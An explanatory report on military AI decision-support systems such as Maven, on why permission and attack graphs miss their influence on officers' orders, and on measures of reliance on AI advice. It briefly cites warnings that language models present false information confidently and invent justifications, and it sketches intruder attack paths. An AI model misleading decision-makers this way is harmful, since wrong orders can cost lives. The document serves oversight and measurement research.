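# Measuring the influence of military AI recommendations that people carry out

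## How does advice from an AI system become a military order?

A military decision-support system is software that gives people information, rankings or recommendations but does not carry out the decision. Current versions use AI to search drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and unit reports, and to turn them into information a staff officer can act on. The best-known American one is the Maven Smart System. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender as foreign counterparts, which armies use mostly to choose targets.

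Software of this kind has no authority to give orders. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, wrote in March 2026, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." His statement establishes who decides, but not how often that person would have ordered something else if the software's output had been different. An officer can make every final decision and still order what the software proposed nearly every time.

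A recipient is a person who receives the system's output and may act on it. Tasking authority is the set of units, weapons or resources that a person may give orders to, such as a battery commander's few launchers or a corps commander's tens of thousands of soldiers. Many recipients, such as image analysts, have no tasking authority, but they matter because their work goes to someone who has it.

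A system's direct reach is what it can command through its own permissions and network access. Its indirect reach is what recipients order because they acted on its output. A program that can only write to a map display has almost no direct reach, but if a corps staff plans from that map, its indirect reach may extend to every launcher in the corps. (Permission graphs and attack graphs, the maps that security engineers draw of who or what can control which machines, chart only the direct kind.)

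In practice, advice and orders are less distinct than the definitions suggest. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe six functions of an AI decision-support system: it ingests data, generates insights for each user, lets users build their own displays, automates steps in carrying out a decision, shares its data with other users, and connects to existing military systems. The fourth function brings advice and orders closest together. Maven prepares a message with the target data and the fire order and sends it to the artillery unit once a human approves the strike, so only that approval separates the advice from the order.

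### What Maven does and who uses it

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to use computer-vision models to search drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. Users now see a platform called the Maven Smart System. The most detailed public description of it is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

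Central Command's installation of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Vision models find possible targets in live video and put a yellow box around each one, and human users check the labels. When a user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks nearby aircraft or launchers, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. From the same screen, the user can order the strike and watch its effects. Large language models came later. According to a former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS, they help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. Anthropic's Claude was still the model behind these functions when CSIS wrote in 2026, but it was due to be removed. In a contract dispute, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which requires contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products, and President Trump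 had ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months. It was unclear which model would replace it in Maven.

Figures for how many older systems Maven has replaced vary. In March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said people had moved detections by hand between "eight or nine" systems. By September the figure was "six, eight, ten", according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Two of these systems are named in other sources. Stanley's testimony to Congress, *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), describes a version of Maven that replaces European Command's old common operating picture, the map of friendly and enemy forces from which a headquarters works. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026) adds that Maven is taking over tasks from the Command Post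 Computing Environment, the Army's earlier software for headquarters.

The military still uses mostly the same systems to carry orders. Maven sends its artillery missions to the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, which the Army and Marines already used to control their guns, and the Air Force still produces its daily flying orders on a decades-old program. Maven has replaced mainly the screens people used to form their view of the situation, which is where its indirect reach comes from.

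The number of Maven users has grown quickly. CSIS put it at more than 20,000 in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put it at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). All the combatant commands, which run US operations in a region or a field such as transport, were using Maven by March (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*). NATO's version reached full operational capability on 22 June (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). Since 1 October, authorized Marines at any echelon of the covered commands have been able to get accounts, according to a service message (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The Pentagon office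 responsible for Maven has become the Super Intelligence Office, as Vincent reported in November (2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

The number of user accounts is a poor measure of an AI system's indirect reach, because a general who can move a division counts the same as a clerk who looks up a fuel report.

### From a detection to an order

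Suppose a drone films a truck under some trees, and the truck might be a rocket launcher. In simplified form, US practice is to find a possible target, identify and locate it, filter for lawful and valid targets, prioritize them, assign a unit, and fire. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes this sequence at the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that refined Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

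First, a drone's crew and the staff who plan its flights decide where its camera points, and they can redirect it. A vision model then marks a truck in the footage. Users can switch the model off or swap it for another, but they have little control over what it misses. The software adds the truck to a list of possible targets and suggests units that could hit it. The staff can reorder the targets to fit the commander's priorities.

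An intelligence analyst then confirms the truck's label, changes it or rejects it, ideally after checking a second source. A targeting officer decides whether to nominate the truck for attack, checks its position against the no-strike list (places and objects that forces must not hit), and picks a weapon and a firing unit. The officer may send the nomination back, lower its priority or drop it. A military lawyer then reviews it under the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. The lawyer only advises, but an objection will usually stop a nomination or send it back for more work.

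The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves the proposal, refuses it or waits. Only approval turns the proposal, which several people have worked on, into an order. The order goes out under the commander's authority even if a delegate approved it and software wrote the text. The firing unit can still halt the mission. Its soldiers check range, ammunition and safety, must refuse a plainly unlawful order, and may call a stop if they see a danger. But an artillery crew typically works from coordinates and an ammunition type, so it is badly placed to notice a mistake about the target, such as a truck that was carrying only timber.

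An air strike planned in advance goes through a longer process. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the joint air tasking cycle, which takes 72 hours from guidance to the start of flying. Several headquarters feed nominations into one prioritized target list, which locks 36 hours before execution. Planners match each target to weapons, aircraft, crews and tankers. The air component commander's headquarters then issues the air tasking order, which assigns every sortie for a 24-hour period. More people handle the nomination, and any of them may catch a mistake or introduce one. The planners have mostly worked in spreadsheets and slides, and a planner with an outdated copy can leave in a target that someone else has since moved to the no-strike list. Targets that turn up too late for the list go through a separate, faster process with a small number of aircraft on call.

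The artillery process now involves far fewer people. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell for urgent targets with roughly 20 people, where the earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff behind it. Most accounts of Maven now repeat this comparison, but it has limits. It rests on interviews and exercises, so it compares performance in exercises with performance in a war. Probasco does not publish the measure of performance. The staff counts may not be comparable either, because the 20 are the people in the cell, while the 2,000 are staff from whom the 2003 cell "benefitted".

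Even if the true ratio is far smaller, fewer people are now involved between a detection and an order. Army leaders told Probasco's team that they hope for 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting targets they dismiss as well as those they choose. If 20 people split the decisions evenly, with one person per decision, they have 72 seconds for each. If two people look at every target, each person has 36 seconds per target. The hourly rate is a goal, not a record of what any unit has done, but it gives an idea of how much checking the planners have in mind.

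### Alerts, recommendations and the shared picture

The form of the software's output affects what a recipient can do with it. An alert draws attention to something, such as the yellow box around the truck or a flag on a battery that is low on rockets. The recipient still has to work out what it means and what to do. A recommendation names an action, such as firing on a particular target with a particular launcher. A person can still reject it, and a log can in principle show whether they did.

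Nobody approves or rejects the shared picture, the common map of who is where that people take as given while they decide about other things. Stanley testified that Maven is a "single-pane-of-glass" for everyone from the forward operator to the president. If the map shows a friendly company two kilometers from its real position, or leaves out a clinic, the analyst, the lawyer and the commander may all check the nomination against the same error, which gives much less protection than three independent checks. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco have a similar worry, that officers' habit of double-checking what they receive, learned over generations, may weaken if they believe the software "already cross-checks everything."

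A ranked list is a recommendation, but it also shows which options are available. An officer who picks the second item instead of the first has still chosen from the software's list, so counting only the times when people accept the top suggestion would understate the software's influence.

### Trusting advice too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. Frequent agreement is not enough to show this bias, because agreeing with a system that is nearly always right may be sensible.

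Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice that one should have followed. For example, an analyst might discard the software's correct detections after seeing it mistake a bus for a launcher.

A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. The staff fires on the timber truck because the label on the screen read "launcher".

An omission error occurs when people fail to act because the automation did not prompt them. For example, the model does not mark a real launcher a kilometer away, so nobody looks there.

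Automation bias tends to enlarge a system's indirect reach, and algorithm aversion tends to shrink it. Indirect reach is distinct from both because it also includes good advice that people rightly follow. The form of the advice may matter too. In a separate review of these systems, CSET warns that language models can present false information confidently and invent justifications for it, which can make users more willing to accept a wrong recommendation.

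### Advice that moves forces without choosing a target

Targeting is a shrinking part of Maven's purpose, though it gets most of the attention. Stanley has listed logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budget data among the system's newer uses, and has said that it is expanding into force disposition (where units are placed), modeling and simulation (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). *Contracting personnel use AI, Maven Smart System simulation during warfighter exercise* (Williamson, 2025) describes Army contracting staff already working with it in an exercise in early 2025. It is less clear how far the logistics work has progressed. Harper quotes Stanley, later in September, as saying the Pentagon is "not good at" integrating supply chains yet.

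Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe in detail one proposed use of Maven, which is to help supply artillery units with ammunition. Units now report their stocks in forms that have a reputation for gaps and errors, and planners coordinate by voice, email and chat. Under the proposal, Maven would combine the planned targets with current stocks and road conditions, continuously update a draft ammunition order, and suggest delivery routes. A commander would review the order and send it.

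A resupply order drafted by an AI system contains no target, and it would normally go out without the target validation and legal review that a strike nomination has to pass. But once the commander signs it, it moves forces as surely as a fire mission does. If its stock figures are wrong, trucks and crews set off down a road that may be under threat, through areas that other commanders control, and a battery somewhere else runs out of rockets.

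## Why do permission and attack graphs leave this influence out?

To find out what a piece of software could affect, security engineers often draw a graph whose nodes represent things such as accounts, machines and groups of users. An arrow from one node to another, called a directed edge, means that whoever controls the first can gain control of the second. A program then follows the arrows from a starting node and lists every node it can reach. For an advisory system in a headquarters, this search finds the system's direct reach but none of its indirect reach through the staff, however closely they follow its advice.

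### How the graphs compute reach

BloodHound, a tool from the security company SpecterOps, maps which accounts and computers can take control of others in Microsoft's identity systems. SpecterOps calls the map an attack graph, but most of its edges come from permissions and settings, which makes it a permission graph. The documentation page *Traversable Edges* gives the example of a service desk that can reset the password of a user called Bob. An attacker who controls a service-desk account can reset the password, log in as Bob and use every permission Bob has. BloodHound therefore draws an edge from the service desk to Bob, and a search for attack paths continues along the edges that lead out from Bob.

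The search follows an edge only if it is "traversable", meaning that the node at its start can take enough control of the node at its end to use that node's outgoing edges. The search begins with a set containing only the starting node. At each step, it follows every traversable edge out of the set and adds the nodes it reaches, stopping when a step adds nothing. The final set is the computed reach. Other relationships stay on the map for people to look up, but the search ignores them. Robbins (2025) explains in *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples* that each traversable edge amounts to a prediction of whether the system that checks permissions will allow or deny an action.

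Attack graphs in the narrower sense also include software flaws. The best-known open-source tool for drawing them is MulVAL, which Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005) built at Princeton. It takes a list of facts, such as which machine runs which program, which programs have known flaws, what traffic the firewalls let through, and who has an account where. It also has general rules, each with a conclusion that follows only when all the rule's preconditions hold. Under one rule, an attacker can run code on a machine if a program there has a flaw that outsiders can exploit to gain privileges, the program listens on the network, and the attacker can send traffic to it.

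Each conclusion becomes a new fact, which may satisfy the remaining preconditions of another rule. An attacker who can run code on a web server can now send traffic to any machine the web server is allowed to contact, perhaps a file server with its own flaw. MulVAL repeats this until the rules yield nothing new, then compares the result with a policy that lists who may access what. The method is fast because it assumes that gaining one privilege never makes the attacker lose another, so a fact stays true once the program has derived it. The reasoning took 15.8 seconds for a synthetic network of 2,000 machines.

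### A graph with twelve batteries

Suppose an advisory system may read two sensor feeds and write to one officer's screen. The officer's account may task twelve artillery batteries.

| From | To | What the permissions allow | Does the search continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory system | Two sensor feeds | Read | No, because reading a feed gives no control over the sensor |
| Advisory system | Officer's screen | Write recommendations | Yes |
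| Officer's screen | Officer's account | Nothing | No, because there is no edge |
| Officer's account | Twelve batteries | Task | Yes |

The search from the advisory system adds the screen in its first step. It stops there because the screen has no outgoing edges, since text on a screen cannot log in, send an order or change anyone's permissions. The computed reach is one screen and zero batteries. A search that starts from the officer's account returns all twelve batteries.

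Now suppose that the program that displays the recommendations has a flaw, and specially crafted data can make it run an intruder's code. MulVAL has a rule for such flaws. If the intruder then gains full control of the workstation, BloodHound represents the next step with an edge from the computer to every user logged on to it, because, as Robbins explains, an attacker with that much control can steal the tokens that prove those users' identities to other machines. The advisory system's computed reach then rises from zero batteries to twelve.

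When a technician patches the flaw, the reach drops back to zero, even though the officer has read the same recommendations throughout and may have ordered every one of them carried out.

### Why the search stops at the screen

An attacker who takes over Bob's account can do anything Bob is permitted to do, including things Bob would refuse to do. An advisory system never takes over the officer's account, and the officer can turn down any recommendation, so an edge that meant "controls" would be false. SpecterOps' *BloodHound Glossary* defines an attack path as a chain of "abusable privileges and user behaviors". Logging on to a computer is a user behavior that attackers can exploit because it leaves a token to steal, but an officer who agrees with a recommendation leaves the system nothing it can use to log in.

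Advice is also authorized output, whereas these tools are designed to find abuse. MulVAL reports a violation when somebody can get access that the policy does not allow. The policy in a headquarters allows the advisory system to write to the officer's screen and the officer to task the batteries. Both actions remain within policy even if the recommendation is wrong. The original MulVAL was also weak on false information. Ou and colleagues wrote no rules for flaws whose only consequence is a loss of integrity, because their data source did not specify what an attacker could alter. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (Tayouri, Baum and colleagues, 2022) found 38 papers that extended the tool, one of which added 54 rules for attacks on machine-learning systems. Such rules help to trace how an intruder could tamper with a model, but a model can also mislead an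 officer when no intruder is involved.

Even a correct edge would show only what is possible. Attack graphs do this "without any indication of what is likely", according to *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011), a report for the US standards agency NIST. For a software flaw, this is often good enough, because a determined attacker can keep trying until the exploit works. But any officer could follow the next recommendation or not, so a yes-or-no edge is the same for an officer who approves 95 recommendations in 100 and for one who approves five.

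Singhal and Ou's remedy is to give each step a probability. In one of their examples, an intruder has a 0.2 chance of breaking into a web server and, from there, a 0.6 chance of breaking into a database, so the chance of both is 0.12. They derive these numbers from public severity ratings of the two security flaws the intruder would exploit. No similar ratings exist for how likely an officer is to carry out an AI recommendation.

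An engineer also can't easily recover the missing edge from the records. The artillery software logs the order under the officer's name, with a time, a target and a battery. The entry may look the same whether the officer worked out the mission alone or approved a message that Maven had drafted. Saving what was on the screen at the time would help, but headquarters still would not know what the officer would have ordered without the advice.

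### The confused deputy

Computer security has a well-known problem in which a user or program without permission to do something gets it done through a program that has permission. Norm Hardy named it the "confused deputy" in 1988, after an incident with a compiler (a program that translates code) on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in a directory that also held the billing records. Users could choose a file for its debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file, which that user had no permission to change. The operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so it let the compiler overwrite the bills.

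AI agents have brought the problem back. Shamir (2026), in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, describes an employee with few permissions who is allowed to use an agent that a colleague built. The agent connects to the company's data with the colleague's credentials, so the employee can use it to reach data that their own account could not open. This is the same pattern Hardy described, though Shamir does not use Hardy's term. BloodHound now represents it with an edge from the agent to the identity it acts as.

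Like the compiler, the officer with twelve batteries holds authority and acts on content from a system that has none. But the compiler wrote to whatever file the user named, and Shamir's agent always connects with its maker's credentials. An edge describes both of these software cases accurately because, unlike in the officer's case, no one makes a decision in between.

The usual fix for a confused deputy, making it use the requester's permission, does not work here either. With that fix, the compiler could write only where the user could have written. In a headquarters, an officer could carry out only those recommendations that the advisory system itself had the authority to order. The system has no such authority, so the army would have to block all its recommendations or give it command of the batteries. Unlike a confused deputy, the officer knows that they are acting on their own authority,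 though they may be wrong about the truck.

### Models that include people

Security researchers know that many attacks depend on what people do, and they have included people in their graphs in several ways. The 2005 version of MulVAL already had a rule for users' actions. In one of Ou and colleagues' examples, an intruder takes over a file server and alters the programs that other machines load from it. The rule treats it as certain that an innocent user will eventually run one of these programs and give the intruder control of that user's workstation.

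A later rule covers careless users. In Singhal and Ou's third example, a secretary visits a malicious website with a probability of 0.8, and the site then exploits a flaw in the browser with a probability of 0.9. By that route alone, the intruder has a 0.72 chance of taking over the workstation. The analyst has to estimate the 0.8, perhaps by asking the system administrators how likely their users are to visit such a site. In a similar example from Tayouri and colleagues, an attacker obtains a careless user's credentials and uses them to run code on a server where the user has an account. In both examples, the person makes one mistake and then has no further part in the attack.

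The TREsPASS research project went further and mapped buildings, networks and staff together. *The Attack Navigator*, by Probst, Willemson and Pieters, compares the result to a car's route planner, with the organization as the map, an asset as the destination and an attack as a route. In their small example, Alice wants a secret from a safe and can get the key from Bob or from a shelf in the reception. The planner normally assumes that the attacker knows everything about the organization, including how to trick its employees. It lists all the attacks the map allows, and a human analyst then dismisses the ones that are impossible or negligible.

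In *Attack Tree Generation by Policy Invalidation*, Ivanova, Probst and colleagues show how to generate such routes automatically. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at its root and the steps toward it on its branches. The program starts with a rule the organization wants to protect, finds the people who could break it and the places where they could do so, and works backward to find what they still need. Their example is Charlie, a care worker whose employer forbids him to take money from his client Alice. To withdraw her money, he must get into her home as someone she trusts, take her card, either take the PIN or extract it from the card, and go to a cash machine. If an attacker needs another person's identity, the program inserts a step for social engineering (tricking people) without specifying how it would work. The tree doesn't include probabilities of success.

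If this method starts from the rule that only the officer may task the twelve batteries, it detects no violation when the officer follows bad advice, because the officer is still the one who tasks them. If it starts from a rule against firing on clinics, it identifies the officer as a possible attacker. The officer already has every permission needed to break that rule, so the tree is complete without the advisory system.

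*Tool-based Risk Assessment of Cloud Infrastructures as Socio-Technical Systems* (Nidd, Ivanova and colleagues, 2015), a case study of a cloud data center, is more explicit about what these models leave open. In its model, a network connection follows a fixed process, but a person who has entered a room is "free to make decisions" there. The model checks whether the person may enter and does not restrict what they do next. Nidd and colleagues also note that attackers usually trick people or break into rooms to gain technical access. An advisory system instead influences someone who already has that access and has to decide how to use it.

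Pieters's earlier ANKH model comes closest to the officer's case because it treats people and things alike. A person can get into a room with a key, and a USB stick can get into a computer through the employee who plugs it in. By the same logic, software could get a battery to fire through an officer. But ANKH only describes who or what can gain access to what, so it can't represent how often the officer agrees.

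An attacker who tricks someone once can gain ongoing access, but an advisory system gains no permission when an officer acts on its recommendation. Suppose an employee falls for one malicious email in 20, and an officer acts on one wrong recommendation in 20. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 20 emails has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. One success may be enough, because the attacker can then use the employee's account until somebody notices. After 20 wrong recommendations, the officer has given one wrong order on average, and will judge the next recommendation afresh.

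The influence of advice can shrink or grow without any change in permissions, so MulVAL's assumption that an attacker never loses access it has gained does not fit either. An officer who catches a bad recommendation may trust the system less the next day, even when it is right. Or the officer may stop checking after seeing a hundred good recommendations in a row.

The defense is different too. A company can teach its staff never to give anyone their password, but an army can't teach its officers never to act on a recommendation without making the system useless.

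### What happens if every recipient gets an edge

The obvious fix is to draw an edge from the advisory system to everyone who receives its output. At first, this gives the right kind of answer in the small graph, where the search now passes through the officer and returns twelve batteries instead of none.

But the officer also reads a weather forecast, a fuel database, email and a map, and each can change what the officer orders. If each gets an edge, they all reach twelve batteries, and the graph no longer distinguishes a program that names targets from one that counts fuel trucks. The sensors would need edges too, because their data shapes the advice, and so would the staff officers who brief a commander. Any program that one of those staff officers reads could then reach everything the commander may order.

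If a permission or attack graph included an edge from Maven to each of its more than 100,000 users, Maven's computed reach would cover nearly everything the combatant commands can do, and their email system would have the same reach. The only permission an engineer could remove to reduce Maven's reach would be people's permission to read its output.

The people who build these tools regard such loose edges as defects. In Robbins's example, a user has an administrator role that leads to an application's account. Only some roles let the user take over that account, so a search that followed every role would find attacks that cannot happen. BloodHound keeps the roles in the graph but adds a traversable edge only for those that give control. Nidd and colleagues describe a similar mistake with firewalls. A model that lets traffic enter and leave a firewall freely will find attacks in which a stream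 arrives as web traffic and leaves as a remote login. Shamir insists on edges with "defensible semantics" and leaves out relationships that SpecterOps cannot yet confirm, even if that makes the graph smaller.

These graphs do include some edges that might not work in practice. BloodHound includes edges for remote logins although its data collector cannot see the firewall rules that might block them. Robbins defends this as an informed assumption, based on years of experience. Inspecting the firewall would settle whether a login works. The assumption that officers generally follow advice has no equivalent check, because the same officer follows some advice and rejects the rest.

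A better, narrower repair is to draw edges only to people with tasking authority, and only for output that recommends an action. The fuel database and the weather forecast then drop out, and the graph can again be used to tell some systems apart. But the shared map and the analyst who confirms that a truck is a launcher also drop out, although both affect what the commander orders. For the officer who remains, the graph still gives twelve batteries, whether they accept nearly every recommendation or nearly none. To show that difference, the edge would need a number, like the 0.8 for the secretary, with a clear account of what the number counts and some evidence for its size.

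Some extensions of MulVAL connect attack graphs to missions. Tayouri and colleagues describe work that combines attack graphs with maps of which missions depend on which systems, and a method for estimating how an attack on a network would affect an organization's business processes. With a graph like this, a headquarters could see that its fire missions would suffer if an intruder shut down the advisory system. But fire missions can depend just as heavily on a radio, which doesn't recommend targets, so showing this dependence doesn't show how much the advisory system influences the choice of targets.

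### What the graphs are good for

Permission and attack graphs serve their intended purpose well, which is to show what an intruder could get access to. Ou and colleagues ran MulVAL on part of a real network with about 700 users and found that a flaw in an image-processing library would give an outsider access to private files. The administrators patched it. The workstations had three other flaws, but only people who already had access could exploit them, and the administrators trusted those people. They could therefore leave those three unpatched and avoid a reboot, which they would not have known from a plain list of the four flaws.

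This evidence comes from MulVAL's own developers and concerns one small network. A computed reach of zero batteries means only that no path exists under the facts and rules the engineer put in the model. In 2005, the tool could analyze 84% of the known flaws in one version of Linux. It could also test a network against undiscovered flaws by assuming one in each program in turn, which took 12 seconds for 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of program.

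Even this limited result is useful for an advisory system, because the claim that the system "only advises" is partly a claim about permissions. An engineer with a permission graph can check whether the account that Maven runs under could send a fire mission to the artillery without a human's approval. If it could, the twelve batteries are within Maven's direct reach, and the headquarters has to fix that before it asks how often its officers approve Maven's recommendations.

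## What exactly should be measured?

Suppose an advisory system recommends 100 strikes in a week and an officer approves 90 of them. The officer has also been watching drone footage and would have ordered 80 of those 90 without any recommendation, so the system added only ten strikes, although the approval log suggests it picked nearly every target. At another headquarters, an officer with no footage also approves 90 of 100, but would have ordered none of them without the recommendations. Both logs show the same approval rate, but the second system caused nine times as many strikes as the first.

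Agreement is therefore a poor measure of influence. Influence is the difference between the order a recipient gives and the counterfactual order they would have given had the system advised something else or nothing. It includes orders that never appear in an approval log. If the first officer would have found five more targets, but the staff spent the week working through the system's list, the advice changed 15 orders by adding ten strikes and preventing five.

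The size of a recommendation's influence depends on what it is compared with. Suppose an officer strikes a certain kind of truck 90% of the time when the system recommends it, 80% when the system shows nothing, and 30% when it labels the truck civilian. The recommendation then raises the strike rate by 10 percentage points compared with showing nothing, and by 60 compared with the civilian label. The 10-point difference is the right measure for a commander who wants to know what would change if the staff switched the system off, while the 60-point difference matters more to someone worried that a faulty model will label civilian trucks as launchers.

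Nobody can observe both the order given with the advice and the order given without it for the same truck. The usual solution is to show the advice in some randomly chosen cases, withhold or change it in the others, and compare how often people give the order. Researchers have done this in American courts with the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for judges who decide whether to release a defendant before trial. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) develops statistical methods for such experiments and applies them to early data from the score's first randomized trial. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. This figure measures agreement, so to find the influence, one also needs to know how often judges made the same decision in cases where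 they did not see the score.

Even a good experiment measures only the net effect of the advice. If officers strike 90% of the trucks with advice and 80% without it, the advice may have changed as few as 10% of the orders or as many as 30%. If it changed 30%, then for every 100 trucks it caused 20 strikes and prevented 10 others.

The result is also specific to the version of the system that people used in the experiment. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulates judges who respond less to a less accurate tool, and finds that a trial of an inaccurate version understates the effect a more accurate one would have on decisions. The simulation assumes the weaker response rather than demonstrating it, but the assumption is plausible. A figure from an early version of Maven could therefore be too low for a later, better one.

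### The measures in use

Most laboratory studies ask participants for a first judgment, show them the advice, and then record their final decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and 20 used this design. Researchers have derived several measures from these three pieces of information, and the measures can give very different numbers for the same person.

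Suppose the first officer writes down a judgment before seeing each of the 100 recommendations to strike. The officer favors a strike in 80 cases and opposes it in 20, then switches to a strike in ten of those 20. Suppose 13 of the recommendations are wrong. In five of those 13 cases, the officer had already wrongly favored a strike. In the other eight, the officer was right to oppose it at first but switched in two.

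| Measure | Formula | This officer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions | 90/100 = 90% | Whether the officer would have decided the same anyway |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the advice ÷ first judgments that differed from it | 10/20 = 50% | How often the two differ, and whether the advice was right |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to right advice ÷ cases with right advice and a wrong first judgment | 8/12 = 67% | All wrong advice |
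| Relative self-reliance | First judgments kept ÷ cases with wrong advice and a right first judgment | 6/8 = 75% | Mistakes the officer and the system share |
| Following rate | Wrong recommendations acted on ÷ all wrong recommendations | 7/13 = 54% | How many of these mistakes the officer would have made alone |

The agreement fraction has the same flaw as the approval log. It does not separate people who relied on the advice from people who had already reached the same view, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. The switch fraction does separate them, and Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance in nearly the same way in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own judgment. They leave reliance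 undefined when the person and the AI agree.

But an officer who disagrees with the system twice in 100 cases and gives in once also has a switch fraction of 50%, with one changed order instead of ten. The number of changed orders matters more for indirect reach.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) sets out separate rates for right and wrong advice, which show whether switching did any good. Our officer accepts two-thirds of the corrections worth accepting and resists three-quarters of the bad ones. The officer follows seven of the wrong recommendations, a following rate of 54%, but five of those mistakes were the officer's own, so only two of the wrong recommendations (15%) caused a mistake. A following rate therefore measures influence only if one subtracts how often people make the same mistake unaided.

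The word "over-reliance" makes this worse, because researchers use it for different fractions, and three studies could report three different figures for the same officer's decisions. In the oldest usage that Raees and Papangelis describe, any acceptance of wrong advice counts, which gives 54%. Counting only the cases where the officer was initially right gives 25%. The formula in their appendix divides the two changed decisions by all 20 disagreements, which gives 10%.

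Guo and colleagues distinguish following advice too rarely from following it in the wrong cases. In the 20 disagreements, the system was right 12 times and the officer eight. An officer who could tell when the system was right would accept those 12 recommendations and get all 20 cases right. The officer in our example accepts ten and makes six mistakes. Accepting only ten makes two of those mistakes unavoidable, and the other four come from misjudging which ten to accept. Telling this officer to trust the system more would not fix those four, though it would increase the system's influence.

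For advice in the form of a number, researchers use the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first judgment to advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final − first judgment) ÷ (advice − first judgment)

If an officer first thinks a mission needs 10 rockets, reads a recommendation of 20 and orders 14, the weight is the change of 4 divided by the initial gap of 10, or 0.4. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down, which would give 2.5.) The weight is undefined when the advice matches the first judgment, and it does not show whether changing the number was wise. An average weight of 0.5 may mean that every officer moved halfway, or that half adopted the advice outright and the rest ignored it.

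Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, show why this weight can vary for the same system. In their model, a person who considers the advice r times as precise as their own prior view gives it a weight of r/(1 + r), so advice that seems equally precise gets one-half. If the person then consults a second source that seems equally precise, the weight of the first falls to one-third. Liu and Sinchaisri separately model the chance that someone consults an AI. In their forecasting experiment with 69 people, some participants never consulted a personal AI assistant when doing so took an extra step. If an officer gives Maven's estimates a weight of 0.6 when using them, but opens them for only half of the missions, the estimates' average weight across all missions is 0.3.

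All the measures that use a first judgment treat it as the counterfactual order, and it may not be. People who know advice is coming may answer carelessly, and others may become reluctant to abandon an answer they have written down. An officer who expected no help might have sent the drone around for another look. Withholding the advice at random avoids this problem, though it requires more cases.

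Language models cause a different difficulty. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people go back and forth with them, accept parts of an answer and reject others, and may absorb a model's framing of a problem without adopting any particular suggestion. If a planner spends an hour developing courses of action with a model, there is no single piece of advice to accept or reject, so a switch fraction can't be calculated. The counterfactual order still makes sense, because it concerns what the headquarters finally orders. One could give the same problem to several staffs, let a random half use the model, and compare the two groups' orders.

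### The human share of a decision

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, approach the problem from the human's side. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask how much of a person's action remains unexplained once one knows what the system showed. They measure this with entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. The entropy of an action X is

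H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of each possible action. If an officer strikes half the time, H(X) is one bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. If the officer always strikes, it is zero. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains when one knows the system's output Y. For a person who makes the final choice with a system's advice, the human share is

H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

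where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two together. The share is 1 if the action is statistically independent of the output, and 0 if the output completely determines the action. (Their 2019 paper subtracts H(X) instead of H(Y) in the numerator, apparently a misprint.)

Suppose the system recommends a strike on half the trucks, the officer strikes half of them, and the two agree 90% of the time whichever way the recommendation goes. H(X) and H(Y) are each one bit. Given the recommendation, the officer's action still has a 10% chance of differing from it, so

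H(X|Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

and the human share is 0.47. It may seem odd that someone who departs from the advice one time in ten gets credit for almost half the decision, but rare departures carry a lot of information because they are hard to predict. With 80% agreement the share is 0.72, and with 99% it is 0.08. An officer who does the opposite of the advice 90% of the time also gets 0.47, because an observer could predict the action equally well.

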